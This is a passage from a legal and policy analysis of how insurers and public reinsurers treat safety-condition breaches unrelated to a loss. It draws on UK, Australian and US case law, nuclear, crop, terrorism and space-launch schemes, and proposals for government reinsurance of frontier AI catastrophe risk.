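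The insurers' remaining argument was that the policy had never covered vehicles with untested drivers, so the company had no claim to which section 54 could apply. The country's highest court unanimously rejected this. The accidents had happened during the period of insurance, and the insurers were refusing to pay only because of something that happened after the contract began. The company therefore kept the payments and the damages for breach of the insurance contract that the lower courts had awarded.

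The Texas Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Greene* and treated the vacancy clause as setting the scope of the cover. In Australia, Greene's insurer would probably have had to pay, because both sides agreed that the vacancy had not caused the damage. Section 54 applies to what the policy allows the insurer to do, so an insurer gains much less there by rewriting a safety condition as an exclusion.

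The insurers' concession made *Maxwell* an easier case. A driver who has not taken a test may drive well, so the lack of a score does not itself make an accident more likely. But testing is meant to keep weak drivers off the road, and the insurers could have argued that untested drivers are, as a group, more dangerous. That argument resembles the whole-term reading of section 11 in *MOK v Argo*. Even if the insurers had won that point, the company could still have recovered under section 54 by proving that neither driver's lack of testing had caused the accident.

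### A policy with its own causal test

Insurers can also write a causal test into the policy. Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025) reported that Hamilton, Ontario, had cyber insurance that excluded a loss if "the root cause" was a lack of multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password.

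On 25 February 2024, attackers got in through a server connected to the internet and disabled about 80% of the city's network. They demanded roughly C$18.5 million, which the city refused to pay. The city restored most of its systems from backups but could not recover a few, including the fire department's records system. By July 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million on the response and recovery.

The insurer refused the city's claim because the city had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. CHCH, a local television station, put the claim at C$5 million, so the refusal cost the city less than some headlines suggested. The city would have borne most of the loss even if the insurer had paid.

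The city did not contest the refusal in court. It hired lawyers to review the decision, and they confirmed that the city had not followed the policy's terms, according to the Hamilton Independent, which quotes the city's staff report. City staff told councillors that the insurer had asked for multi-factor authentication in late 2022, more than a year before the attack. One councillor complained that the city had known in 2023 that it did not comply.

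Even without a statute, a clause like this protects the policyholder from being refused cover over an unrelated lapse. If an employee with legitimate access had sabotaged the network, the city should have kept its cover despite the missing multi-factor authentication. The clause is also narrower than an ordinary warranty to use such authentication, which under the older English rule would have ended cover for every kind of attack.

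It is unclear what "the root cause" means. Accident investigators often use the phrase for an underlying failure that allowed the others to happen, and they may identify several. Some press coverage of the staff report described the missing login step as a root cause but not the only reason the attack succeeded. According to the Hamilton Independent, the city's auditor also found that recommendations from a 2021 security audit were largely unimplemented before the attack.

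If the attackers needed both weaknesses to succeed, each was a but-for cause, and the insurer would win under a test of whether the breach contributed to the loss. Under the clause, the city could have argued that neither weakness was "the" root cause. The insurer could have replied that the attackers would not have entered the network if multi-factor authentication had been in place. No court has decided between these readings, and the published accounts do not explain how the insurer or the lawyers chose one. An insurer could avoid the ambiguity by defining the link in the policy, for example by excluding losses that would not have happened if the policyholder had used multi-factor authentication.

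## When insurer and reinsurer apply different tests

A causal-link rule can require a direct insurer to pay a claim even though the policyholder broke a safety condition. The reinsurance is a separate contract, so the reinsurer may still be able to refuse to pay if that contract contains the same condition and a stricter rule about breaches.

English law lets an insurer and its reinsurer apply different tests because of an old theory that a reinsurer insures the original ship or factory a second time, rather than the direct insurer's liability to the policyholder. That liability only gives the direct insurer enough of a stake to buy the cover. As a result, Lord Mance explained in the House of Lords case *Lexington Insurance Co v AGF Insurance Ltd* (2009), usually known as *Wasa v Lexington*, the direct insurer must prove both that it was liable under the policy and that the reinsurance covers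 the loss, unless the reinsurance contract has special terms.

### The fish farm without a watchman

The leading case on lapses unrelated to the loss is *Forsikringsaktieselskapet Vesta v Butcher*, which the House of Lords decided in January 1989. London brokers thought insuring fish farms could be lucrative. According to *Reinsurance, Brokers and the Conflict of Laws*, a journal note on the case, they drafted wording for both the policies and the reinsurance and agreed it with the underwriters. Local insurers would sell the policies and pass most of the risk to London.

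Vesta, a Norwegian insurer, sold one of these policies to a fish farm in Norway. It kept 10% of the risk and reinsured 90% in London. Both contracts contained a warranty that the farm's owners would keep a 24-hour watch over the site, and a clause that made the policy "null and void" if they did not.

The owners objected when they saw the watch clause. According to another note, *Forsikringsaktieselskapet Vesta v. Butcher*, Vesta telephoned the brokers to say the owners could not comply and that it would wait for confirmation that this was acceptable. The brokers did nothing, Vesta did not follow up, and the reinsurers never heard about the problem.

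A violent storm then caused the loss of more than 100,000 fish. Nobody had been keeping the 24-hour watch, but a watchman could not have prevented the loss. Norwegian law governed the policy and, regardless of the policy's terms, allowed an insurer to rely on a breach only if the breach had helped cause the loss. Vesta therefore settled the claim for 2.75 million kroner.

English law governed the reinsurance, and in the 1980s it still required strict compliance. The reinsurers refused to pay their 90%, about 2.5 million kroner. If they had been right, Vesta would have borne the whole loss instead of the 10% it had agreed to keep.

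Vesta won in all three courts, although the judges gave different reasons. The trial judge, Mr Justice Hobhouse, held that English law governed the reinsurance but that Norwegian law determined the effect of the clauses that appeared in both the reinsurance and the policy. In the House of Lords, Lord Templeman reasoned that the reinsurers had promised to pay 90% of whatever Vesta owed under the policy, so a warranty had to have the same effect in both contracts unless the reinsurance expressly provided otherwise.

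Lord Lowry focused on the words "failure to comply", which appeared in both contracts. The parties to the reinsurance knew that it covered a Norwegian policy, and they could have consulted a Norwegian "legal dictionary" to find out what effect the words had in Norway. A failure irrelevant to the loss had no effect on cover there, so it had none under the reinsurance either. Two other judges agreed with both speeches. The fifth, Lord Griffiths, doubted that the watch warranty had become part of the reinsurance.

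The Lords reached this result by interpreting the reinsurance contract, without changing the English rule on warranties, so a reinsurer could still have avoided the result with clear wording. Lord Templeman thought such wording would be inconsistent with the concept of reinsurance, and Lord Griffiths doubted there was a market for it.

### The unclassed vessels

An insurance policy and its reinsurance are "back to back" when both cover the same losses. In *Vesta*, the reinsurance had copied the warranty from the package. In the High Court case *Groupama Navigation et Transports v Catatumbo CA Seguros* (1999), the reinsurance contained a separate warranty in slightly different words.

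Catatumbo, a Venezuelan insurer, covered a Venezuelan company's fleet on condition that the vessels kept their class rating. Groupama and four other insurers reinsured half the risk. A storm damaged two vessels in August 1997, and the owners claimed US$5,460,778 for repairs. Investigators found that neither vessel had been in class at any time during the cover, though both had undergone regular surveys.

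Catatumbo was still willing to pay. It thought that Venezuelan law might not let it rely on a breach that had not caused the damage, and it also wanted to reward the owners' good claims record. The reinsurers asked the court to declare that they owed nothing. They argued that their own class warranty was independent and had its full effect under English law.

Mr Justice Steel decided the point on the assumption that the breach had not caused the damage and that Venezuelan law therefore required Catatumbo to pay. He found nothing in the reinsurance to suggest that it was not back to back with the policy, and held that its warranty had the same effect as the Venezuelan one. The Court of Appeal agreed in July 2000. Insurance Law Monthly's *Reinsurance* describes the resulting presumption as a strong one that only clear wording can displace. Lord Justice Tuckey, one of the appeal judges, thought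 that reinsurers who take on international business accept the risk that foreign laws give warranties less effect.

Section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 has since reduced the problem, because it applies to reinsurance as well as direct insurance. Vesta could now try to prove that the missing watch could not have increased the risk of the storm damage. Catatumbo might still need the presumption, because section 11 does not cover terms that define the risk as a whole, and the Law Commissions gave a ship's class as an example of such a term. A direct insurer would also need the presumption if its reinsurer had contracted out of section 11.

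### Where the presumption stops

In *Wasa v Lexington*, the American insurer Lexington had covered the aluminium company Alcoa against damage to its property from July 1977 to July 1980. Alcoa later had to clean up pollution that had built up between 1942 and 1986. The Supreme Court of Washington State, applying Pennsylvania law, held Lexington liable for all the damage because some of it had existed during those three years. Lexington settled for about US$103 million and claimed on its reinsurance, which covered the same three years. Two of its London reinsurers, Wasa and AGF, refused to pay for damage outside that period.

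The Court of Appeal found for Lexington, but the House of Lords unanimously reversed it. Under English law, which governed the reinsurance, a contract covering three years clearly did not cover damage from the other four decades. Lord Brown pointed out that, on Lexington's argument, a reinsurer that had agreed to cover only three months would have owed just as much.

The Lords also found no foreign legal "dictionary" that the parties could have consulted in 1977. The policy let Alcoa sue in any American state and did not choose a governing law. When the parties made the contracts, nobody could have predicted that a trial judge in Washington would settle on Pennsylvania law as a common rule for a lawsuit involving some 70 insurers and 58 sites.

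A dispute over a safety condition would be closer to *Vesta* than to *Wasa*. Lord Mance thought it relatively easy to give a warranty the same effect in both contracts, but much harder to do so for something as basic as the period of cover. Even so, a direct insurer with public reinsurance could not safely rely on the presumption that the two contracts provide the same cover.

Lord Collins stated it for proportional facultative reinsurance, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premium and losses on one policy. He reasoned that a reinsurer that receives half the premium can be expected to pay half the losses. A government that pays only for losses above a set level, across many policies and perhaps without charging a premium, has made a different bargain. An AI developer's policy might also leave the governing law open, as Alcoa's did, and American courts would not have to follow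 the English cases.

### What a "follow the settlements" clause does

Direct insurers try to protect themselves with a clause requiring the reinsurer to "follow the settlements". Without one, an insurer that settles a doubtful claim may have to prove to its reinsurer that it was liable. Perry's *The limitations of "back to back" as a concept in reinsurance* sets out the test for these clauses from *Insurance Company of Africa v Scor* (Court of Appeal, 1985). The reinsurer must pay its share if the claim falls within the reinsurance as a matter of law and the insurer settled in good faith and in a proper and businesslike manner.

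Suppose a hospital claims that an AI model disrupted its systems, and the developer's insurer settles for $600 million although the evidence is unclear. The clause prevents the reinsurer from arguing that the model was not to blame, or that a harder negotiator would have paid $500 million. The clause still allows the reinsurer to rely on a safety condition in the reinsurance itself, because a breach of that condition may take the claim outside the reinsurance as a matter of law.

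Lexington's contract had such a clause, and the reinsurers accepted that its settlement was honest and businesslike, but Lexington still lost. A court judgment against the direct insurer does not guarantee reinsurance cover either. Crowell & Moring's *Lexington v. Wasa* (2009), a law firm's note to clients, stressed that the American court's interpretation of the policy had not bound the London reinsurers.

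The Court of Appeal's *Amlin Corporate Member Ltd v Oriental Assurance Corporation* (2014) shows how exposed a direct insurer can be, although the breach in that case was closely related to the loss. A Philippine ferry, the *Princess of the Stars*, left Manila on 20 June 2008 despite a storm warning and capsized in a typhoon the next day, killing more than 800 people. Oriental, a local insurer, had covered the ferry company's liability for cargo, and London reinsurers had covered Oriental for losses above 50 million pesos. Both contracts had a warranty against sailing under a typhoon warning, and the reinsurers had agreed to follow Oriental's settlements.

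Cargo owners sued in the Philippines. The reinsurers asked the English courts to declare that the breach released them, before Oriental had made any claim on them. Oriental wanted the English case to wait because it would have to deny in London the breach it was alleging in the Philippines. In 2012 the courts refused to pause it. According to i-law, the Court of Appeal was not sure that the two contracts were back to back. The reinsurance, for example, left out the policy's exception for ships that had sailed before a warning.

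HFW's *Insurance Reinsurance Bulletin* (2012) reports that two of the three judges agreed reluctantly, and quotes one remark that the reinsurers had put "their reinsured Philippine minnow in a hopeless and invidious position". The reinsurers won their declaration in 2013 and kept it on appeal, when the Philippine courts were still three to five years from deciding the cargo claims. If those courts found against Oriental, it would have to pay the claims without its reinsurance.

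### A gap of $19 billion

The same thing could happen on a much larger scale after an AI catastrophe. Suppose a developer misses a required check on which employees can copy its model's weights. Months later, an outsider with an ordinary account uses the model to damage an electricity grid. The missed check does not contribute to the attack, which causes an insured loss of $20 billion. The direct insurer has agreed to bear the first $1 billion, and a government has agreed to reinsure the other $19 billion.

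The insurer has $6 billion available for claims and owes $4 billion to its other policyholders, such as homeowners and drivers. If the government pays, the insurer can meet every claim and have $1 billion left. If a causal-link rule binds only the insurer and the government refuses to pay because of the missed check, the insurer has $6 billion to pay $24 billion in claims. If everyone it owes ranks equally and no other fund helps, each receives 25 cents per dollar owed.

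| Rule for the direct insurer | Rule for the public reinsurer | Government pays | Victims of the attack receive | Other policyholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-link rule | The same causal-link rule | $19 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Causal-link rule | Strict compliance | Nothing | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Strict compliance | Strict compliance | Nothing | Nothing from the insurer | $4 billion |

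The outcome in the second row would be disastrous for the insurer and for its customers who have nothing to do with AI. An insurer that foresaw this outcome would sell the developer only as much cover as it could afford without the government, $2 billion in this example. After a loss, it would have a strong incentive to argue that the lapse contributed to the loss, even if it thought otherwise. Oriental was under similar pressure. The Court of Appeal observed that it had "little option" but to deny the cargo claims once its reinsurers denied liability.

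An insurer may also have to pay a claim that its reinsurer can refuse when both contracts have a causal-link rule but the rules differ. If there is a 25% chance that the missed check contributed to the attack, an insurer subject to Nebraska law would have to pay, but a reinsurer relying on section 11 could refuse, as with the fiercer warehouse fire.

The burden of proof can also leave the insurer paying a claim it cannot recover from the reinsurer. If nobody can establish how the attacker succeeded, the insurer loses to the developer in Nebraska because it cannot prove a causal link. It then loses to the reinsurer because section 11 requires the policyholder, which under the reinsurance is the insurer, to disprove one.

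### Ways to close the gap

A government can close the gap in the statute that creates the public reinsurance, in the reinsurance contract, or in both. It could:

- Apply one causal-link rule to the policy and the reinsurance, with the same burden of proof, and forbid the parties to contract out. The statute would have to mention reinsurance expressly, since several American insurance statutes exclude it.
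- Promise to pay its share whenever the direct insurer is legally liable under the policy. Lord Phillips accepted in *Wasa* that reinsurers could write such a contract if they chose. The government could still refuse to pay for a dishonest or careless settlement.
- Leave the developer's safety conditions out of the reinsurance, or provide that they have only the effect there that they have in the policy. The reinsurance could still impose duties on the insurer itself, such as inspecting the developer every year.
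- Require both contracts to name the same governing law. Lord Mance recommended this to the market, but it would not be enough if that law allowed the reinsurer to contract out.
- Have one court or tribunal decide whether the lapse mattered, with the developer, the insurer and the government all bound by its answer. An insurer would then not have to argue opposite cases in two places.
- Pay the insurer first and dispute the breach afterwards. This would keep the insurer solvent during the dispute, but it would have to repay the money if it lost.

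An insurer could also protect itself by promising the developer no more than the first $1 billion plus whatever it collects from the government. This would keep the insurer from going bankrupt, but the missing $19 billion would fall on the developer and, if the developer could not pay, on the victims. Nebraska's statute might also prevent the insurer from relying on such a clause after a lapse unrelated to the loss.

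A clause allowing direct claims against the reinsurer, like the one MOK used for its petrol cargo, would help if the insurer became insolvent for some other reason, because the reinsurance money would go straight to the claimants instead of to all the insurer's creditors. But the reinsurer could still raise the same breach as a defence against the claimants.

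## What existing public schemes do when a safety rule is broken

Congress has already created schemes that can use federal money to cover losses from nuclear accidents, failed harvests, terrorist attacks and rocket launches, and some proposals for public reinsurance of AI use these schemes as models. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), for example, cites nuclear energy and agriculture as precedents. The schemes differ on whose breach of a rule counts, what the consequences are and whether the breach must be linked to the loss.

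The crop and terrorism schemes are reinsurance, because the government pays insurers. The nuclear and launch schemes provide for the government to cover what a company owes to people it has harmed.

### Nuclear reactors

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American law on compensation for nuclear accidents. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), written for a group of nuclear contractors, says the Act was meant to guarantee money for victims and to limit the liability of private companies so that the industry would grow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the scheme for commercial reactors, and the Department of Energy runs it for contractors at its own sites.

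A reactor owner must hold a set amount of private insurance. Under the *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies*, a standard contract in the federal regulations (eCFR), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) promises to cover liability to the public above that amount. This promise "shall not be affected by any failure on the part of the licensee" to meet its obligations under the contract.

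Suppose the owner of a small test reactor must hold $10 million of insurance but lets the policy lapse, and a leak then causes $30 million of harm to its neighbours. The government still owes the $20 million above the required amount. The lapse affects only who pays the first $10 million.

The exception is damage to the owner's own property. The contract covers some such damage away from the reactor site, and the owner's failure to meet its obligations can affect the payment even if the failure had no link to the damage. The NRC also need not pay for damage that results from the owner neglecting to protect its property after learning of an accident.

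The rules on running the reactor safely come with the operating licence, not the contract, and the NRC enforces them separately. In March 2026, it issued a notice of violation to Dominion Energy for failing to maintain an emergency water pump properly at the Virgil C. Summer plant, according to NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026). The U.S. Code also allows the NRC to fine a licensee up to $100,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

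The government's promise now matters mainly for smaller reactors. The contract limits its share to $500 million or $560 million minus the required insurance, whichever is less. An owner that must hold $100 million of insurance therefore has up to $460 million of government cover. For large power stations, the required amount includes contributions that the owners of all large reactors must make after an accident. The Department of Energy's 1999 *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* put the total at $9.43 billion, so the government would pay nothing under this formula.

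The reactor owner and anyone else the contract protects give up several defences if the NRC decides that an accident is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which broadly means one that causes substantial damage outside the site. They cannot argue that they took reasonable care, that the victim was careless or that an unforeseeable outside event caused the accident. They also cannot rely on a time limit if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The waivers do not cover punitive damages or claims by anyone who deliberately caused the accident.

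The waived defences are ones used against victims, not ones an insurer uses against its policyholder. But because the waivers make fault irrelevant, a victim can collect without proving that anybody broke a safety rule. The waivers apply only to an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and remain largely untested. The NRC decided in 1980 that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify, and it does not appear to have declared such an occurrence since.

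### Energy Department contractors

The government's indemnity for Energy Department contractors is much larger. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) gives a limit of about $13.7 billion for an accident in the United States, a figure set in 2018. The indemnity protects the contractor and almost anyone else who may be liable. In an example from the 1957 debates, it would protect an airline whose badly maintained aircraft crashed into a reactor. The indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

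The indemnity does require a link between the accident and work for the department. The standard clause, *Nuclear hazards indemnity agreement* (2024), covers liability that arises "out of or in connection with the activities under this contract". The department has relied on this limit in a dispute with the Cotter Corporation, which bought radioactive waste for its own commercial use and later faced lawsuits over it. Cotter argued that it was entitled to the indemnity because a government contractor had produced the waste, but the department replied that the connection with government work was too weak.

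In 1988 Congress gave the Department of Energy power to fine the contractors it indemnifies. Section 2282a of Title 42 of the U.S. Code allows a penalty of up to $100,000, before adjustment for inflation, for each breach of a nuclear safety rule, with each day counted separately. The department must consider the gravity of the breach and the contractor's culpability, record and ability to pay. It can fine a contractor even if the breach caused no harm, and the section does not reduce the indemnity.

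The contractor therefore pays for a lapse unrelated to the loss, while victims can still rely on the government's money. But the fine may be far smaller than the harm a breach could cause. For non-profit contractors, the penalties cannot exceed the fees they receive under the contract in a year. Until 2005, seven named contractors were exempt, including the University of California for its work at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

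### Why Congress chose fines

By 1985 environmental groups were objecting that the indemnity protected careless contractors. Keiki Kehoe, speaking for several of them, told a House committee that the government should compensate victims in full and then recover the money from any contractor whose negligence had caused the accident. Under this proposal, a contractor could have faced an enormous bill for a breach linked to the loss.

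Contractors strongly opposed a right of recovery. They argued that it would lead to more litigation because courts could not reliably distinguish between levels of negligence. An Energy Department official told a Senate hearing in October 1985 that the department "would not object" to recovery for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Four months later the department advised against it, because such imprecise terms might lead contractors to withdraw.

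According to Brown, the House Energy Committee split 21 to 21 in July 1987 on an amendment that combined fines with recovery, and the full House then rejected it by 226 votes to 193. In March 1988 the Senate approved fines by 94 votes to 0. The same day, it set aside a recovery proposal by 53 votes to 41, even though an amendment had already capped the recoverable amount at the contractor's fee.

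Congress also considered fines that depended on an accident. In 1986, a Senate committee approved a proposal for penalties of up to $10 million if a contractor's gross negligence or wilful misconduct led to a nuclear accident or a precautionary evacuation. The final law instead punishes each breach of the safety rules, so the department can act before anyone is hurt.

The department's 1999 report explains that proposals to withdraw indemnity for gross negligence had raised worries that the department might be unable to hire good contractors and that victims might not be compensated promptly. A right of recovery would largely have avoided the problem for victims, so the case against such a right rested mainly on the worry about hiring.

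That argument has some force, because few companies could survive a bill for billions of dollars, but it is weaker against a limited right of recovery. A House proposal in the early 2000s would have covered only intentional misconduct by a contractor's senior managers, and only up to the contractor's profit from the contract. Congress dropped this too from the final 2005 Act. Yet contractors had evidently accepted some exceptions for fault, since for harm unrelated to radiation the department already refused to reimburse those whose managers had acted in bad faith, committed wilful misconduct or failed to use prudent business judgment.

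In 2002 testimony to the U.S. Senate, Guttman pointed out that the rules for Defense Department contractors limit indemnity for wilful misconduct, while there was no evident limit for Energy Department contractors, and suggested that Congress consider whether there was a reason for the difference. In the consultation for the 2023 report, some respondents called the scheme corporate welfare and argued that its funds would not cover a disaster on the scale of Fukushima.

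The department replies that the indemnity "enhances, rather than detracts from" contractors' motivation to work safely, because it comes with safety rules and fines. But Congress could impose the same rules and fines on companies without indemnifying them. The department also depends on these contractors, so it has an interest in defending the arrangement.

### What has happened after actual breaches

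By January 1999 the Energy Department had imposed 28 fines totalling $1,995,000, averaging about $71,000. It had also paid $78 million and $20 million to settle two lawsuits over a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio. The neighbours who brought the larger case had accused the plant's operator of wilful misconduct, among other things, but the government still paid under the indemnity. Most of the events at Fernald took place before Congress introduced the fines.

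In a recent breach that harmed nobody, Mid-America Conversion Services, a contractor that processes depleted uranium in Ohio, used a crane that was overdue for inspection. The company found the mistake the next day and blamed workers for ignoring their training. It argued to the department that the breach deserved a lower classification and a smaller fine because it had caused "no release or harm".

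The Department of Energy's *Final Notice of Violation* (2026) rejected this argument and stated that "actual harm is not required" for a violation of that severity. Management weaknesses that could have led to harm if the contractor had not corrected them were enough. This test resembles the one in section 11 of the UK Insurance Act 2015, except that it does not tie the breach to an actual loss. The contractor faced a fine but kept its indemnity, whereas the insurer in the Texas case *Puckett* tried to refuse a whole claim over an overdue aircraft inspection.

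Enforcement was slow. The Department of Energy issued its final notice in January 2026 for deficiencies that occurred between 2019 and 2022, according to its short case summary, *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026). The company could still ask for a hearing or judicial review.

### Crop insurance

Federal crop insurance protects farmers against poor harvests. Private insurers sell the policies, while a government corporation reinsures them and subsidises the premiums. The scheme has two kinds of safety rule, and the consequences of breaking them are very different.

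The Federal Crop Insurance Act excludes losses due to a farmer's neglect or failure to follow good farming practices, which are broadly the methods that local agricultural experts recognise as suitable for producing the expected yield. The exclusion applies only to the part of the loss that poor farming caused.

Suppose a policy guarantees 150 bushels of maize an acre, but drought and neglected weeds reduce the harvest to 80. If the weeds account for 30 of the missing bushels, the insurer counts those 30 as harvested and pays for 40 bushels instead of 70. Australia's section 54 treats partial losses in a similar way.

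A farmer who disagrees with a decision about what counts as good farming can ask the government to reconsider it and then go to court. The court can overturn the decision only if it was arbitrary or capricious, so the insurer and the government have an advantage in disputes over what the farmer should have done.

The other kind of rule concerns conservation. A farmer who drains a protected wetland to grow crops, or farms highly erodible land without an approved conservation plan, can lose the premium subsidy. The farmer can keep the insurance by paying the full premium. Congress removed the subsidy penalty from crop insurance in 1996 and restored it in 2014.

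For example, suppose a farmer's premium is $50,000, of which the government pays $30,000. If she breaks the wetland rule, she has to pay the whole $50,000. If hail then destroys a crop worth $400,000, she can still claim under her policy. The breach, which has no link to the hail, costs her $30,000 a year but not the claim. She generally loses the subsidy only from the insurance year after the final decision on her breach, so the government cannot wait for a disaster and then look for violations.

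A weakness of this penalty is that some farmers who lose the subsidy may decide they can no longer afford insurance. A farmer who drops crop cover mainly risks her own income, but a company that drops liability cover also puts at risk compensation for the people it harms.

Crop insurers handle claims every year, so they have far more practice than those who run the other schemes at separating the effects of a breach from other causes of loss. They can often inspect the field and compare it with neighbouring farms.

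### Terrorism insurance

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002, after the 11 September 2001 attacks led many insurers to stop covering terrorism. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover on broadly the same terms as their other cover. After an attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, each insurer bears losses up to a deductible of 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year. The government pays 80% of losses above the deductible, subject to overall limits. An insurer with a $100 million deductible and $600 million of losses would receive $400 million.

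To receive this money, the insurer must have told the policyholder how much it was charging for terrorism cover and what share of losses the government would pay. It must also handle claims properly and certify to the Treasury that it has met the Act's requirements. The Act does not require a policyholder to have guards, barriers or any other protection.

These conditions apply even when the breach did not contribute to the loss. Suppose an insurer forgets to tell a hotel owner about the government's share, and a bomb later destroys the hotel. The missing notice did not make the attack more likely, but on the Act's wording the government may not reimburse the insurer for the claim. The hotel owner can still claim from the insurer, so the insurer bears the cost of its own mistake.

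The government shares in losses that the policy covers, so the policyholder's own lapse matters only if it affects what the insurer must pay. If the hotel had broken a fire-alarm condition but state law still required the insurer to pay, the loss would count towards the government's share. This largely avoids the mismatch between insurer and reinsurer in *Vesta v Butcher*.

The Treasury does not appear to have certified any attack under the Act, so nobody knows how strictly it would enforce the disclosure condition after a disaster, when refusing to pay could make an insurer insolvent.

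### Commercial space launches

A company that launches rockets under a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must insure against harm to other people, up to an amount that the FAA sets. For claims above that amount, the law provides for government payments of up to $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) explains that this arrangement, often called an indemnity, is really a process for asking Congress for money. The President submits a compensation plan, and Congress decides whether to fund it.

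Section 50915 of the U.S. Code forbids payment for any part of a claim that "results from willful misconduct by the licensee or transferee" (a transferee is a company that takes over the licence). A breach therefore bars payment only if it was wilful and caused the harm. Carelessness does not bar payment, and neither does a deliberate breach of an unrelated rule.

The FAA's version in the eCFR differs slightly from the statute in referring to wilful misconduct "by the party seeking payment". Suppose a launch company's managers knowingly ignore a fault, the rocket hits a town, and the victims sue both the company and an innocent engine supplier. Under the FAA's wording, the supplier could receive government money to pay its share. Under the statute it probably could not, because the harm resulted from the licensee's misconduct. The statute should prevail if the two conflict, and the town's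 residents would then depend on the companies' own money.

The FAA's rules on eCFR take the same approach to the government's own losses. The launch company has to pay for damage to government property above the required insurance only if its wilful misconduct caused the damage.

If an insurer refuses a claim because of an exclusion that is usual for that type of insurance, the statute also lets the government pay the claim from the first dollar, subject to the same process in Congress. It is unclear whether this would apply if the insurer relied on a broken safety condition instead of an exclusion. The outcome could depend on how the insurer had worded the term, as in the Texas vacancy case *Greene*.

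The government does not appear to have paid any claims under this scheme, so nobody has tested the rule on wilful misconduct. The FAA does pursue breaches that cause no loss. In September 2024 it proposed to fine SpaceX $633,009 over two launches in 2023, alleging that the company had used a control room and a fuel facility without approval.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Whose breach counts? | What does it cost? | Must it be linked to the loss? | Experience of breaches |
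|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | The reactor owner's | Fines; possibly payment for its own property, but not for victims | No | The NRC regularly issues notices of violation |
| Energy Department contractors | The contractor's, including its employees' and suppliers' | Fines, while the indemnity continues | No | 28 fines by January 1999, and more since |
| Crops: farming practices | The farmer's | The part of the claim that poor farming caused | Yes | Insurers deal with breaches every season |
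| Crops: conservation | The farmer's | The premium subsidy, while cover continues | No | The rule has applied again since the 2014 Act |
| Terrorism | The insurer's | Government reimbursement, while the policyholder keeps its cover | No | None after an attack |
| Space launch | The launch company's | Government payment for the harm | Yes, and the breach must be wilful | Fines, but no government payments |

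None of these schemes withdraws cover for harm to other people because of an unrelated lapse by the company that caused the harm. The launch scheme comes closest, but it withdraws cover only for wilful misconduct that led to the loss.

Nuclear losses most resemble those that frontier AI could cause. In both industries, a few companies could each cause rare but enormous harm to other people, and private insurers cannot cover all of it. But the NRC has detailed nuclear safety rules and decades of experience enforcing them, so it can punish specific violations. A nuclear accident also starts at a known place, whereas an AI system could cause harm through many users in several countries at once.

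The terrorism scheme is closer to AI reinsurance in legal form, since the government pays insurers, which deal with the policyholders. It also covers deliberate attacks, which could include attacks that use AI. However, the policyholder in the terrorism scheme is usually a victim, such as a hotel owner, while an AI developer's own safety lapse might have helped the attacker.

Launch companies, like AI developers, could harm people who have no connection with them. The FAA estimates the largest loss that a particular launch is likely to cause and sets the required insurance accordingly, but nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an AI model that millions of people use for different purposes.

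Crop insurance is the least similar to reinsurance of frontier AI, because farmers insure their own harvests and the causes of a poor harvest are often visible. An investigator can usually distinguish drought damage from weed damage, but might not be able to tell whether better testing would have prevented a particular AI accident.

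## Applying the tests to a frontier AI developer

Several writers have proposed public reinsurance for losses from frontier AI, usually with the American nuclear scheme as a model. In most versions, a developer's own insurance pays first, the AI industry then contributes through a shared fund, and the government covers the largest losses. The proposals contain much less detail about the safety conditions a developer would have to meet, and none appears to address a breach unrelated to the loss.

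### The proposals

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making frontier developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove carelessness and could sue only the developer, whose liability the law would cap. Developers would have to insure this liability, and government reinsurance would be reserved for risks that private insurers cannot cover at all. A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government charge fees as insurer of last resort and return them to the industry to fund research on reducing those risks.

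Stetler proposes compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for rare, extreme losses. The pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, unlike the contributions reactor owners make after a major accident.

In July 2026, 37 people from insurers, universities, research institutes and AI companies published the report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). They expect private insurers to be able to cover, with some strain, catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, they think governments would have to provide most of the money. An insurer owned jointly by the AI companies, and bonds sold to investors, could cover part of the losses before the government's share begins. In return for its backing, the government could impose security requirements, demand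 transparency or charge premiums.

Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme and introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, which it needs to set a sensible size for the scheme. Congress would also have to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event.

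The right size for each layer of AI cover remains an open question. The CSIS paper credits Trout and colleagues with a design for AI in which about $500 million of risk stays in private hands and an industry pool covers the low tens of billions. But their figures of about $500 million and $13 billion describe the existing nuclear scheme, and they label the proportions in their diagram of AI cover as illustrative. Even $500 million would exceed the largest cover that CSIS reports for OpenAI, which was up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025.

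Under the formula in its standard contract, the government now has nothing to pay for large nuclear power stations, although both papers also present it as the top layer of the nuclear scheme. An AI scheme that copied the formula unchanged might end up with no public reinsurance.

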